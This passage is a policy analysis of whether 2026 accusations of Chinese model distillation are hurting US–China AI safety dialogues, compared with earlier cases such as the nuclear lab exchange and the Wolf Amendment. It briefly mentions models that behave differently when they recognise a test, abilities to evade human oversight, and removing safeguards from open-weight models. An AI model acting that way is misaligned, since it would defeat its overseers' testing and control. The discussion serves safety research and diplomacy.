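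The new subject explains this shift better than the accusations do. Anthropic had announced Mythos that same month, and the London text describes systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Scientists who expect serious damage within a year have little reason to spend a meeting designing an international body that would take several years to build. Domestic testing also lets each country keep its models away from the other's engineers, which could suggest that the accusations caused the shift, but the Venice plan had already relied on domestic authorities 17 months before Anthropic's accusation.

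The official Chinese translation is, if anything, slightly more cooperative than the English version. The signatories ask states in the English version to "commit to prevention efforts", and in the Chinese to commit to working together to prevent the threats. The Chinese text also describes each country's testing capacity as *zizhu* (自主), a word that is closer to "independent" than to "domestic" and that Beijing often uses when discussing technological self-reliance. The differences are small, but they suggest that the Chinese signatories were comfortable promising joint work as long as each country controlled its own testing.

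The statement does not mention model theft or the security of weights. This omission is surprising because the signatories recommend keeping the most dangerous models behind access controls, and a stolen copy would bypass them all. IDAIS's summaries of its first four statements don't mention theft either, so leaving it out of the London statement was probably not a new precaution.

One recommendation would nevertheless help against distillation. The scientists who signed the document, including Yao and Zhang, asked developers to use identity checks to detect misuse and keep malicious people away from models with advanced cyber abilities. Such checks would also catch many of the false accounts described in the American accusations. The text is about criminals and does not endorse excluding users because they are Chinese, a practice China's commerce ministry later complained about.

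A month later, on 18 and 19 May, the Singapore government hosted a larger meeting. By then the White House had issued its memorandum and the State Department had raised distillation with other governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, up from 88 authors from 11 countries in the first edition (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025).

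Five of the steering committee's 14 members came from Chinese institutions, including Yao, Xue, Zhang and the head of Shanghai AI Lab. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum also sat on the committee, so the forum's new role in tracking distillers evidently did not stop senior Chinese scientists from working with it on safety research.

The other contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, the three labs that Anthropic had accused by name in February. Their absence would be consistent with accused companies withdrawing, but none of the three is prominent in the earlier IDAIS lists either, so they may never have been part of these circles. Alibaba's future participation will be more informative, because its researcher contributed in May, before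 the American agencies and Anthropic publicly named the company in September.

The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety or security institutes also took part, as did the European Union's AI Office. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct ties to the Chinese government. Nobody represented CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. This suggests that Chinese officials' technical advisers were easier to bring to a safety meeting than their American counterparts.

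Casper and Mindermann come closest to discussing the theft dispute when they argue that rivals should cooperate because research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". The National Committee's participants had already asked both countries to respect intellectual property in October 2025, and competitors have always kept some secrets, so this exception might not be a response to the distillation dispute. Casper and Mindermann also say that sharing much of what safety research learns would put each party at little or no competitive disadvantage, though an American official who believes that Chinese labs will copy anything useful would probably disagree.

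The wording became narrower and more practical after February, while the best-known Chinese signatories stayed. Neither fact looks much like a reaction to accusations of theft. However, the London and Singapore meetings both took place before the September advisory, so their texts can't show how Chinese experts responded to it.

### Senator Sanders's panel

The clearest public attack on unofficial contact in 2026 targeted Senator Bernie Sanders. On the evening of 29 April, he held a public meeting on Capitol Hill called "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". The speakers were Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Chinese accounts, including Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), give the date as 30 April because Xue and Zeng joined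 at seven in the morning China time.

Sanders opened by saying that four American companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centres that year, then asked whether scientists such as Hinton were exaggerating when they spoke of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to the transcript in Pekingnology, Zeng thought the danger was real. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe, and that a mathematical proof of complete safety might be impossible. Zeng's institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threats, all of which resembled things people already do to each other. Zeng suggested that an AI trained on human data also learns human vices.

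Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. Xue described a system that regulates quickly, accepts some gaps and fixes them later, and reserves heavy penalties for clear dangers to the public, but said it still had weaknesses. Xue also called the story of a US–China AI race "inaccurate" and asked the two countries to find "safe zones" of common interest, suggesting safety standards and technical protocols as a good start. Zeng agreed but was impatient with more declarations and wanted "concrete, implementable" steps that engineers could carry out.

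These were fairly ordinary Track II ideas that the two scholars could have expressed just as freely at a conference in Geneva, but in Washington they caused a small controversy. Fox News reported that Sanders was facing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials while supporting policies that could slow American AI. The Washington Post's hostile editorial noted that Xue and Zeng wanted the United Nations to help create guardrails. Bessent and several Republicans added the criticisms described earlier.

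The critics did not mention stolen models, even though the White House had issued its memorandum on distillation only six days before. The attack is therefore good evidence that contact with Chinese experts carries political risk in the US, but it gives little reason to think that accusations of theft determine how great that risk is.

It is also hard to find an effect on the Chinese guests. Tsinghua's institute published a favourable account of the event two weeks later, which it would hardly have done if the event had embarrassed the university. Xue was on the Singapore steering committee that same month. Zeng is not on the Singapore list, but that alone is weak evidence of an effect. Any deterrent effect is more likely on the American side. A politician less secure than Sanders, or a university that depends on federal grants, may have seen the coverage and decided not to invite anyone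 from Beijing.

### Sanctions and the NeurIPS boycott

A month before the Sanders panel, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, came closer to shutting out Chinese researchers. Its organisers introduced a rule restricting people from institutions under US sanctions, then reversed it in March 2026 after a boycott threat.

The rule was about complying with sanctions, although its timing might suggest a connection with Anthropic's accusation in February. Washington had sanctioned or blacklisted Chinese technology institutions for years over other matters, such as military links and surveillance, and had not yet punished any frontier lab for distillation. The rule could therefore have caused the same quarrel even if nobody had accused Moonshot of copying a model.

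Theft accusations could still have this effect. If the US sanctioned Moonshot or Alibaba for distillation, as Bessent suggested in July, organisers of conferences or Track II meetings would have to ask their lawyers whether they could pay for a Moonshot engineer's hotel, or even let the engineer take part. The answer would depend on the kind of sanctions. Those on MiraclePlus in October mostly restrict investment, so they should affect a conference less than a full ban on dealings would.

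The reversal also shows that Chinese scientists have some power in these disputes. A leading AI conference without them would lose many of its papers and much of its claim to represent the field. That power doesn't protect a small safety dialogue, because few people would notice if they boycotted it.

### China's limits on travel

Beijing has restricted foreign travel by some of its AI researchers since 2025, apparently because it fears that they will reveal confidential work, that foreign companies will recruit them, and that the US will have them detained. These restrictions may do more than any American policy to keep Chinese frontier developers away from meetings in the US.

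The first fear, that Americans might extract secrets from Chinese engineers who travel to the US, mirrors Washington's fear that foreigners will steal frontier AI. The travel limits developed alongside US accusations of theft and are not only a response to them. The fear of brain drain has even less to do with the accusations. It became more pressing as Chinese models improved and their developers became more valuable, and it would give Beijing a reason to keep them at home even if relations were excellent.

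Fear of detention is more closely connected to the accusations. Chinese officials remember that Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request in 2018. That case concerned alleged fraud, not stolen technology, but it showed that a business trip could end in an extradition hearing. Engineers at companies that American agencies have publicly accused of using false accounts now have a more specific reason to worry, because some of the alleged methods would be crimes and they can't easily know whether a prosecutor has prepared a case.

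The accusations of 2026 did not create the travel limits on Chinese researchers, which came a year earlier, though the advisory of September 2026 may have made them stricter. OpenAI had already said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, so some official in Beijing could have had that complaint in mind. But DeepSeek's sudden success that month gave Beijing plenty of other reasons to guard its researchers.

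The limits have not stopped all travel. Yao and Zhang went to London in April 2026, and Chinese company researchers contributed to the Singapore report. Senior academics seem freer to travel than the people who train models at private labs, which would suit a government that wanted to take part in safety discussions without exposing its companies' methods. Restricting lab staff still weakens the talks, because a professor can explain why deception in AI systems is worrying but may not know how Moonshot tests for it.

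### Missing records

Counting meetings may make unofficial dialogues look healthier than they are, because organisers usually publish their successes. They rarely announce that a meeting fell through because a company withdrew its engineers or a consulate delayed a visa. IDAIS names the people who signed its statements, not everyone it invited, so someone who attended but disliked the text may not appear. The National Committee lists its delegates without saying who declined.

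Comparing Chinese researchers' contacts with Americans and Europeans could help explain any decline in US–China meetings. Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Chinese lab researchers kept meeting Europeans after September 2026 but stopped meeting Americans, American policy would be a likely reason. If they stopped meeting both, Beijing's own restrictions would be a better explanation. The four dialogues preceded the 2026 accusations, so they provide only a baseline.

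The best evidence about what happens in these meetings comes from a few participants' accounts. Edelman and Hass spoke for the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in July. Xiao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, wrote about researchers' fears in early September. Geopolitechs described other Track II meetings in May. All these accounts describe distrust that makes the work hard but did not stop it.

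All of these people believe in dialogue, and most have spent years on it, so they have some reason to emphasise that it survives. They also all gave their accounts before the 8 September advisory. Since then Brookings has held at least one public discussion, which China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered in October, but a public panel is a poor guide to what a Chinese engineer will say in a closed meeting. Researchers at the six accused companies who used to attend such meetings would be the most useful sources, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

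## Earlier US–China cases in which espionage charges met cooperation

People who took part in older dialogues have often retired and written about what happened, while those in current ones have good reasons to keep quiet. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory until 1997. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes an exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories that collapsed when Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. Later charges over space technology, commercial hacking and university research had quite different effects.

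### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

The exchange began in 1994, when the State Department approved contacts between the three US weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The scientists worked on protecting plutonium and enriched uranium from theft, controlling nuclear exports, and checking compliance with a nuclear test ban.

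Washington had a self-interested reason to help. Busch (2002) explains in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* that Chinese officials had said their system for controlling nuclear material resembled the Soviet one. The Soviet system relied more on guards and a tightly policed society than on measured inventories, and it weakened badly when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The programme was small and closely supervised. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists a year at each American laboratory, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford assessment (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Each country paid its own costs. A group of officials from several US agencies approved the subjects, and counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors and briefed the American travellers.

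China also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining, which inspectors need to tell apart from those of nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998).

In July 1998 the scientists opened a model storage facility near Beijing with motion detectors, hand-geometry readers, radiation detectors at the doors, a barcode inventory and tamper-resistant seals. Late that year they agreed to plan how to use one of these techniques at a working fuel plant. They also wanted to rehearse a test-ban inspection and discuss how to verify a ban on producing material for bombs.

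At the same time, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was investigating China's acquisition of American missile and space technology. In October 1998 it widened its inquiry to include the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee finished a classified report in January 1999. The public version, released on 25 May, said that China had stolen classified information on the W-88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Two days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China "has never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", the Arms Control Association reported.

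Chinese institutions had already started to withdraw. In February 1999 the nuclear testing institute put off joint work on verifying the test ban, and a civilian institute postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, then cancelled a trip to Sandia, one of the three US laboratories. He told his hosts that a Chinese official's visit to a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

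The espionage charges explain the first cancellations better than the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade does, because the bombing came about three months later. American aircraft hit the embassy on 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington. This would probably have interrupted the exchange even without the espionage charges.

Congress then banned most visits to the three laboratories by citizens of "sensitive" countries, including China and Russia. The ban took effect in November 1999 and ended on 12 October 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000). The exchange with China did not restart when the ban ended, and two years later Busch found that nobody had authorised new contacts.

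The accusation was partly true. In April 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah told the director of the CIA that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Nobody has proved that the W-88 information came from Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the affair, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and was never charged with spying.

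Investigators cleared the exchange itself of any part in the espionage, according to Busch, but it ended anyway. The US lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex. Prindle reported that the American embassy had called a 1997 workshop on export controls the "only inroad" into the military side of that complex. China lost help with protecting its nuclear material, although it kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories on other subjects. Hecker thought that ending the exchange was a mistake. He has a personal stake in this history because he helped found the exchange and ran an accused laboratory, but Busch, who had no part in the programme, also thought it was a mistake.

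### How nuclear cooperation partly returned

Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004. US–China relations were good, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had recently called them the best since Nixon's first visit. But General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research and production, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

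Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, supported the request. He could get other officials to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial, because the Cox Report had convinced them otherwise. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Chinese media had spread the Cox Report's claims, and much of the public believed them. The pioneers of China's bomb found that even friends and relatives seemed to think they had copied it. The government held a gala to give them medals. Hecker heard this from the people concerned, who may have exaggerated, but it fits Qian's request that Washington acknowledge the joint work had been worthwhile. Qian did not demand that Washington withdraw the accusation of spying.

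This seems to be the closest parallel with the distillation dispute. The September 2026 advisory's claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese engineers' work is more insulting than a claim that they broke an American company's rules, because it implies that their achievements are not really their own. It most insults the engineers who would have to explain their safety tests to Americans.

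Cooperation resumed sooner in areas further from weapons. In May 2005 Los Alamos led a second demonstration near Beijing, with China's civilian nuclear institute. American laboratories also helped to secure radioactive material near the venues for the 2008 Olympics. On 18 March 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre in Beijing. Zhang (2016), in *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, observed that even then they were cooperating in every area except the military sector, which was arguably the most important. The civilian work took about six years to recover, while the exchange between the weapons laboratories has not recovered after 27 years.

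Private contacts continued throughout. CAEP stopped dealing with the US laboratories but kept meeting the National Academies and John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist. After Hecker moved to Stanford, he held workshops in Beijing on nuclear terrorism and tracing stolen material, which analysts from CAEP's theoretical institute attended. The workshops reached some of the people the official programme had lost, but university researchers could not install seals and detectors in a Chinese plant.

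Private American and Chinese experts are again standing in for their governments. Strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held unofficial talks at the centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

Congress has also restored the ban on visits in a new form. A December 2024 law bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three laboratories starting 15 April 2025 (Ambrose, 2024). The energy secretary can grant waivers. The law also exempts nonproliferation exchanges under treaties and other binding agreements, according to the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. The 1990s exchange rested on letters between agencies and laboratories, so it might not have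 qualified for the exemption.

### The Wolf Amendment

In April 2011 Congress used a paragraph in a spending bill to bar NASA from working bilaterally with China or hosting official Chinese visitors. The paragraph's sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, was worried about Chinese spying and human rights abuses. NASA immediately suspended its working groups with China's space agency and its only active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which was on geodynamics, according to the Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011).

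There was little cooperation to stop, so the ban's main effect has probably been to discourage people from proposing joint projects. It has lasted because it suits both Republicans and Democrats. The ban is part of an annual spending law, so Congress could end it in any year by leaving it out. In April 2023 Bill Nelson, NASA's administrator under President Biden, told Congress that the ban was adequate as written, SpaceNews reported.

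Several kinds of work still get through:

- Projects that include other countries are generally allowed, according to Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*.
- NASA can work with China directly if the FBI certifies the activity and the agency notifies Congress. In practice this has mostly meant aviation and Earth science, The Space Review found.
- American scientists can work with Chinese colleagues if they use no NASA money.

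Scientists who do use NASA money may not write a paper whose only other author is a colleague at a Chinese university, or send that colleague their data directly, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*. Officials have also applied the law more broadly than Congress wrote it. In 2013 NASA's Ames centre turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets. Some American astronomers threatened a boycott, Wolf himself objected that the law did not cover individuals, and NASA reversed the decision.

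Moon samples that China brought back in 2020 have been a test of the law's exceptions. NASA told American researchers in 2023 that they could apply to study the samples, and in April 2025 China's space agency announced that Brown University and Stony Brook University would be among the borrowers. China Daily still cited the samples as an example of the law hurting American science.

There is now political pressure for stricter enforcement. *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, criticised NASA-supported research that involved Chinese institutions, including several with links to the defence industry. The report is evidence that contact continued under the law and that scientists who use the exceptions risk a congressional inquiry.

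The amendment also bears on AI because it covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as well as NASA, as Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* notes. The science office issued the April 2026 memorandum on distillation. In May 2011, it took part in talks with Chinese officials despite the new law. Justice Department lawyers later advised that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law. Having that office lead the AI dialogue could restart this dispute.

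### Commercial hacking, 2014 to 2018

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese army officers for breaking into the computers of a trade union and five American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the charges and on the same day suspended a working group on cyber issues that the two governments had set up in 2013. This is the clearest case of China suspending a government channel because of a charge of theft. The suspended channel dealt with the subject of the charges, but China left others open, and in November 2014 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced a major agreement on climate change.

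The US then added the threat of sanctions. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed them against foreigners who profited from hacking. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, The Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's senior security official, to Washington for several days of negotiations.

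On 25 September Xi and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The original working group never resumed, but 16 months after China walked out of it, officials were again discussing hacking.

Evidence on whether China complied is mixed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the break-ins it could attribute to China-based groups had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Most of that fall came before the agreement, starting around the middle of 2014. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers and the American government's actions. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the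 Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the agreement was announced.

Both companies could count only the attacks they detected, so they would have mistaken hackers who hid their attacks better for ones who had stopped. It is also hard to tell from a break-in whether the hackers wanted to help a company, which the agreement forbade, or an army, which it allowed.

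By 2018 American officials thought the agreement had failed. In November Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies, and the American and British governments accused Beijing of breaking its promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which had removed much of China's reason to keep that promise.

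The agreement therefore probably reduced commercial hacking for a year or two, or at least helped to keep it low. This is the best evidence that accusations backed by a credible threat can lead to cooperation. But Obama could offer Xi a simple exchange, a state visit without new sanctions. The 2015 agreement also covered the conduct the US had complained about, whereas the published results of the September 2026 summit did not mention distillation.

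### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. But in many of the best-known cases, prosecutors instead charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from the US agencies that paid for their research. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in only 19 of them. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

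Several cases against academics under the Justice Department's China Initiative collapsed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful perception of bias, though he had found no evidence of actual bias.

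Two surveys measured how scientists reacted to the China Initiative. In the summer of 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona worked with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, to survey 1,949 faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at leading American universities. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 12 percent of the other scientists. About 20 percent of those of Chinese descent had unexpectedly ended or suspended work with people in China in the previous three years, compared with 12 percent of the others. Among the scientists who had done so, 79 percent of those of Chinese descent and 27 percent of the others said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the initiative.

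The second survey, which Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues published in 2023, covered 1,304 Chinese American faculty members and ran from December 2021 to March 2022. It asked how safe they felt and what they planned to do:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the US | 61% |
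| Had won federal grants and now avoided applying for them | 45% of grant winners |

People who were frightened or angry may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Neither survey had a measurement from before 2018, so some of the effects reported may have come from the pandemic, which closed China's borders and increased hostility to Asian Americans. The Arizona survey is stronger evidence because it had a comparison group of other scientists. The pandemic kept them out of China too, but they were much less likely to blame the initiative for a broken collaboration.

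The two governments' science and technology agreement, signed in 1979, remained in force throughout the initiative. Most of the damage happened when individual scientists decided not to answer an email or apply for a grant, so it would not have shown up in a list of official meetings and agreements. Something similar could happen at IDAIS and similar meetings, where many of the people who connect the two countries have ties to both.

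### What separated the cases

| | Nuclear laboratories | NASA | Commercial hacking | China Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the charge become law? | Yes, for 11 months, and again from 2025 | Yes, every year since 2011 | No, but the president authorised sanctions | No, prosecutors used existing law |
| Did leaders want a deal? | They wanted good relations, but would not meet China's condition | The White House did, to some extent, but Congress did not | Yes, before a state visit | No |
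| Did the cooperation touch the allegedly stolen technology? | Same laboratories, different subject | Yes, since rockets and missiles are closely related | No, officials discussed hacking itself | Sometimes, but much of it was basic research |
| Did private channels continue? | Yes | Yes, without NASA money | Yes, through think tanks | Yes, but many scientists withdrew |
| What happened to the cooperation? | Civilian part returned after about six years | Still restricted | New talks after 16 months | Agreement survived, individual work suffered |

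The damage lasted longest in NASA's case because of a law, the Wolf Amendment. A president can quickly drop a threat of sanctions, but ending the amendment would require a majority in Congress to vote for something that opponents could call a gift to China. The nuclear exchange, however, stayed closed for years after its first ban ended, because the belief that the cooperation had been a mistake was enough to cause lasting damage without a law.

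Leaders made the difference in 2015, when they wanted an agreement on the disputed subject itself. General goodwill between leaders achieved less. George W. Bush and Premier Wen Jiabao got on well in 2003, but that did not produce one sentence in a letter to General Qian. The results also depended on how close the cooperation was to the alleged theft. Cooperation on civilian nuclear security recovered, but cooperation involving the weapons laboratories, where the theft had supposedly happened, did not.

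Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in several ways at once. The hacking talks, for instance, recovered fastest partly because they didn't require scientists to show foreigners anything. If the pattern holds, the prospects for an AI dialogue are mixed. Both presidents wanted one in 2026 and Congress had not banned it, but it concerns the same models that American agencies say Chinese companies copied.

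The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on controlling nuclear weapons while stealing secrets about them. Soviet spies had taken designs for the first atomic bomb from Los Alamos, and both countries spied on each other throughout the Cold War. They still agreed on a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limits on missile defences in 1972. The 1972 treaty also barred them from interfering with each other's spy satellites, because each side used these to count the other's weapons. In the autumn of 1986 Moscow held an American journalist, Nicholas Daniloff, after the FBI had arrested a Soviet spy, yet Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik within weeks and signed a major missile treaty the next year. Fear of nuclear war gave both governments a strong reason to continue, and each expected the other to spy. Neither argued that talks should stop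 because the other's weapons existed only through theft. It is less clear that Washington and Beijing fear advanced AI as much.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

The largest difference between AI and these earlier cases is that private companies hold the technology, which makes contact between AI experts harder to shut down. The US government owned Los Alamos and funded NASA, so Congress could use a short provision in a bill to stop their scientists from meeting Chinese colleagues. A similar law for AI could stop CAISI's model testers from meeting their Chinese counterparts, but it would not by itself stop a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI from signing an IDAIS statement.

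Similar contact between American and Chinese AI companies is harder to arrange. In the 1990s the State Department could ask the weapons laboratories to work with China, and the laboratories did so. No agreement between Trump and Xi would oblige Anthropic to explain its safety tests to Moonshot. Los Alamos was supposedly the victim of Chinese spies, but its leaders wanted the cooperation to continue, and the accusers were mostly in Congress. In AI, the alleged victims are making the accusations themselves.

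The 2015 agreement would also be harder to repeat because the companies now accused of distilling American models are privately owned. Before that agreement, the US had charged Chinese army officers, whom Xi could order to stop. A promise that governments will not "knowingly support" theft would cover the companies only if Beijing were helping them, and the American agencies have alleged at most that Beijing probably knew about the distillation.

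China is also much more technically advanced than it was in 1994, when Hecker found CAEP's facilities primitive and expected China to have more to learn from the exchange than the United States did. That imbalance made it easy to describe cooperation as a gift to China. Chinese AI models are now close to the best American ones, so the two countries could learn from each other, but both also have more to hide.

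AI is also changing much faster. The seals and detectors that American scientists demonstrated in 1998 were still useful when civilian cooperation resumed in 2005. Methods for testing AI models have changed almost completely in less time than that, so a six-year break would do far more harm to an AI dialogue.

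## What the two sides can discuss while guarding secrets

The two governments can discuss some AI safety subjects without revealing anything they want to protect, but not others. Officials can compare definitions of "loss of control" without disclosing anything about a model, but neither government can prove that a model is safe without letting the other examine something valuable. Analysts who think security measures and safety talks are compatible assume that the governments can find useful subjects that don't require either to reveal its secrets.

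### Which safety research leaks least

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of technical work. For each, they asked whether working with a rival could:

- advance what the most capable models anywhere can do
- help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its work
- expose other national secrets, such as how a country protects its digital infrastructure
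- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
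| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They concluded that protocols and verification suit rivals best, though they did not rule out the other two. They based their ratings on reasoning rather than measurement. The ratings apply to research on verification, which reveals much less than verification itself. Two countries could jointly invent a way to check how much computing power a data centre has used, but an inspector who went inside to carry out the check might also learn what hardware and security systems it has.

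The two sides can discuss protocols safely because a standard mostly records what both already know. For the same reason, both sides may learn little from the discussion.

Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier than protocols, but many Americans want to begin with testing. In May an article from the Carnegie Endowment compared model tests to crash tests for cars and suggested that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams. Bucknall and colleagues see more risk in evaluations partly because techniques that bring out a model's best performance in a test can also improve it in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may also contain specialist knowledge that the rival lacks.

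Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work on tests for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers. That would prevent most leaks, but it would also leave out the dangers that brought the two governments together. A better compromise would be to discuss how to run tests for extreme risks, while each country keeps its weapons questions and best techniques secret. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan gave two examples that would fit, according to China Daily: how to build test environments that contain a model, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

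Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, made a similar distinction for unofficial meetings. They thought experts could safely share technical details of tests for abilities that would help a model evade human oversight. They also warned that people who discuss which research their country is funding may reveal how capable its models are without meaning to.

### What both countries' documents already have in common

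In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already agreed. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company papers, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discussed. Two of the researchers separately graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

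The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy. It was strong for unreliable systems and for users not knowing enough about the AI they are using. Among rules and methods, it was strong only for using AI to improve safety and for consulting outside groups. It was moderate for model testing and for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. So the two countries agreed more about ordinary product safety than about the risks that an AI dialogue most needs to cover.

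Part of the difference was that the two sides meant different things by the same words. A state-linked Chinese think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on whether AI made chemical weapons easier to build. Officials from the two countries could therefore agree to test for "chemical risks" and run quite different tests.

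These findings are now old, and the American side of the comparison relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. But the overlap on extreme risks has probably grown. Xiao notes that the Trump administration's June 2026 documents on AI security promote evaluations of frontier models. China's own safety framework, first issued in September 2024 and expanded a year later, covers loss of control and biological misuse. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, was a lead author of both 2025 papers, so they are not fully independent of each other.

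Two of the findings matter especially for the theft dispute. Documents from both countries treated the theft of model weights as a danger. A report from several Chinese AI laboratories mentioned it as early as 2021, and Tencent later described ways to protect weights. But the documents overlapped only weakly on rules about what developers must disclose. This could limit an incident channel, because a government can't warn the other side about an incident that its own companies haven't told it about.

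### From shared words to shared weights

The possible subjects for talks can be sorted by how much each government would have to reveal:

| Subject | What a government reveals | What the other can be surer of | What a spy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk vocabulary | What it means by its terms | What its officials are talking about | Almost nothing |
| Test methods | How its experts look for dangerous abilities | Whether those experts know their job | Ways to get more out of a model |
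| Incident alerts | That something went wrong, and roughly what | Whether it will admit a failure | A laboratory's weak points |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | How developers made a model refuse dangerous requests | Whether the protections work | Training methods, and ways to remove the protections |
| Inspection of weights | The model itself | Much of what the model can do | The model itself |

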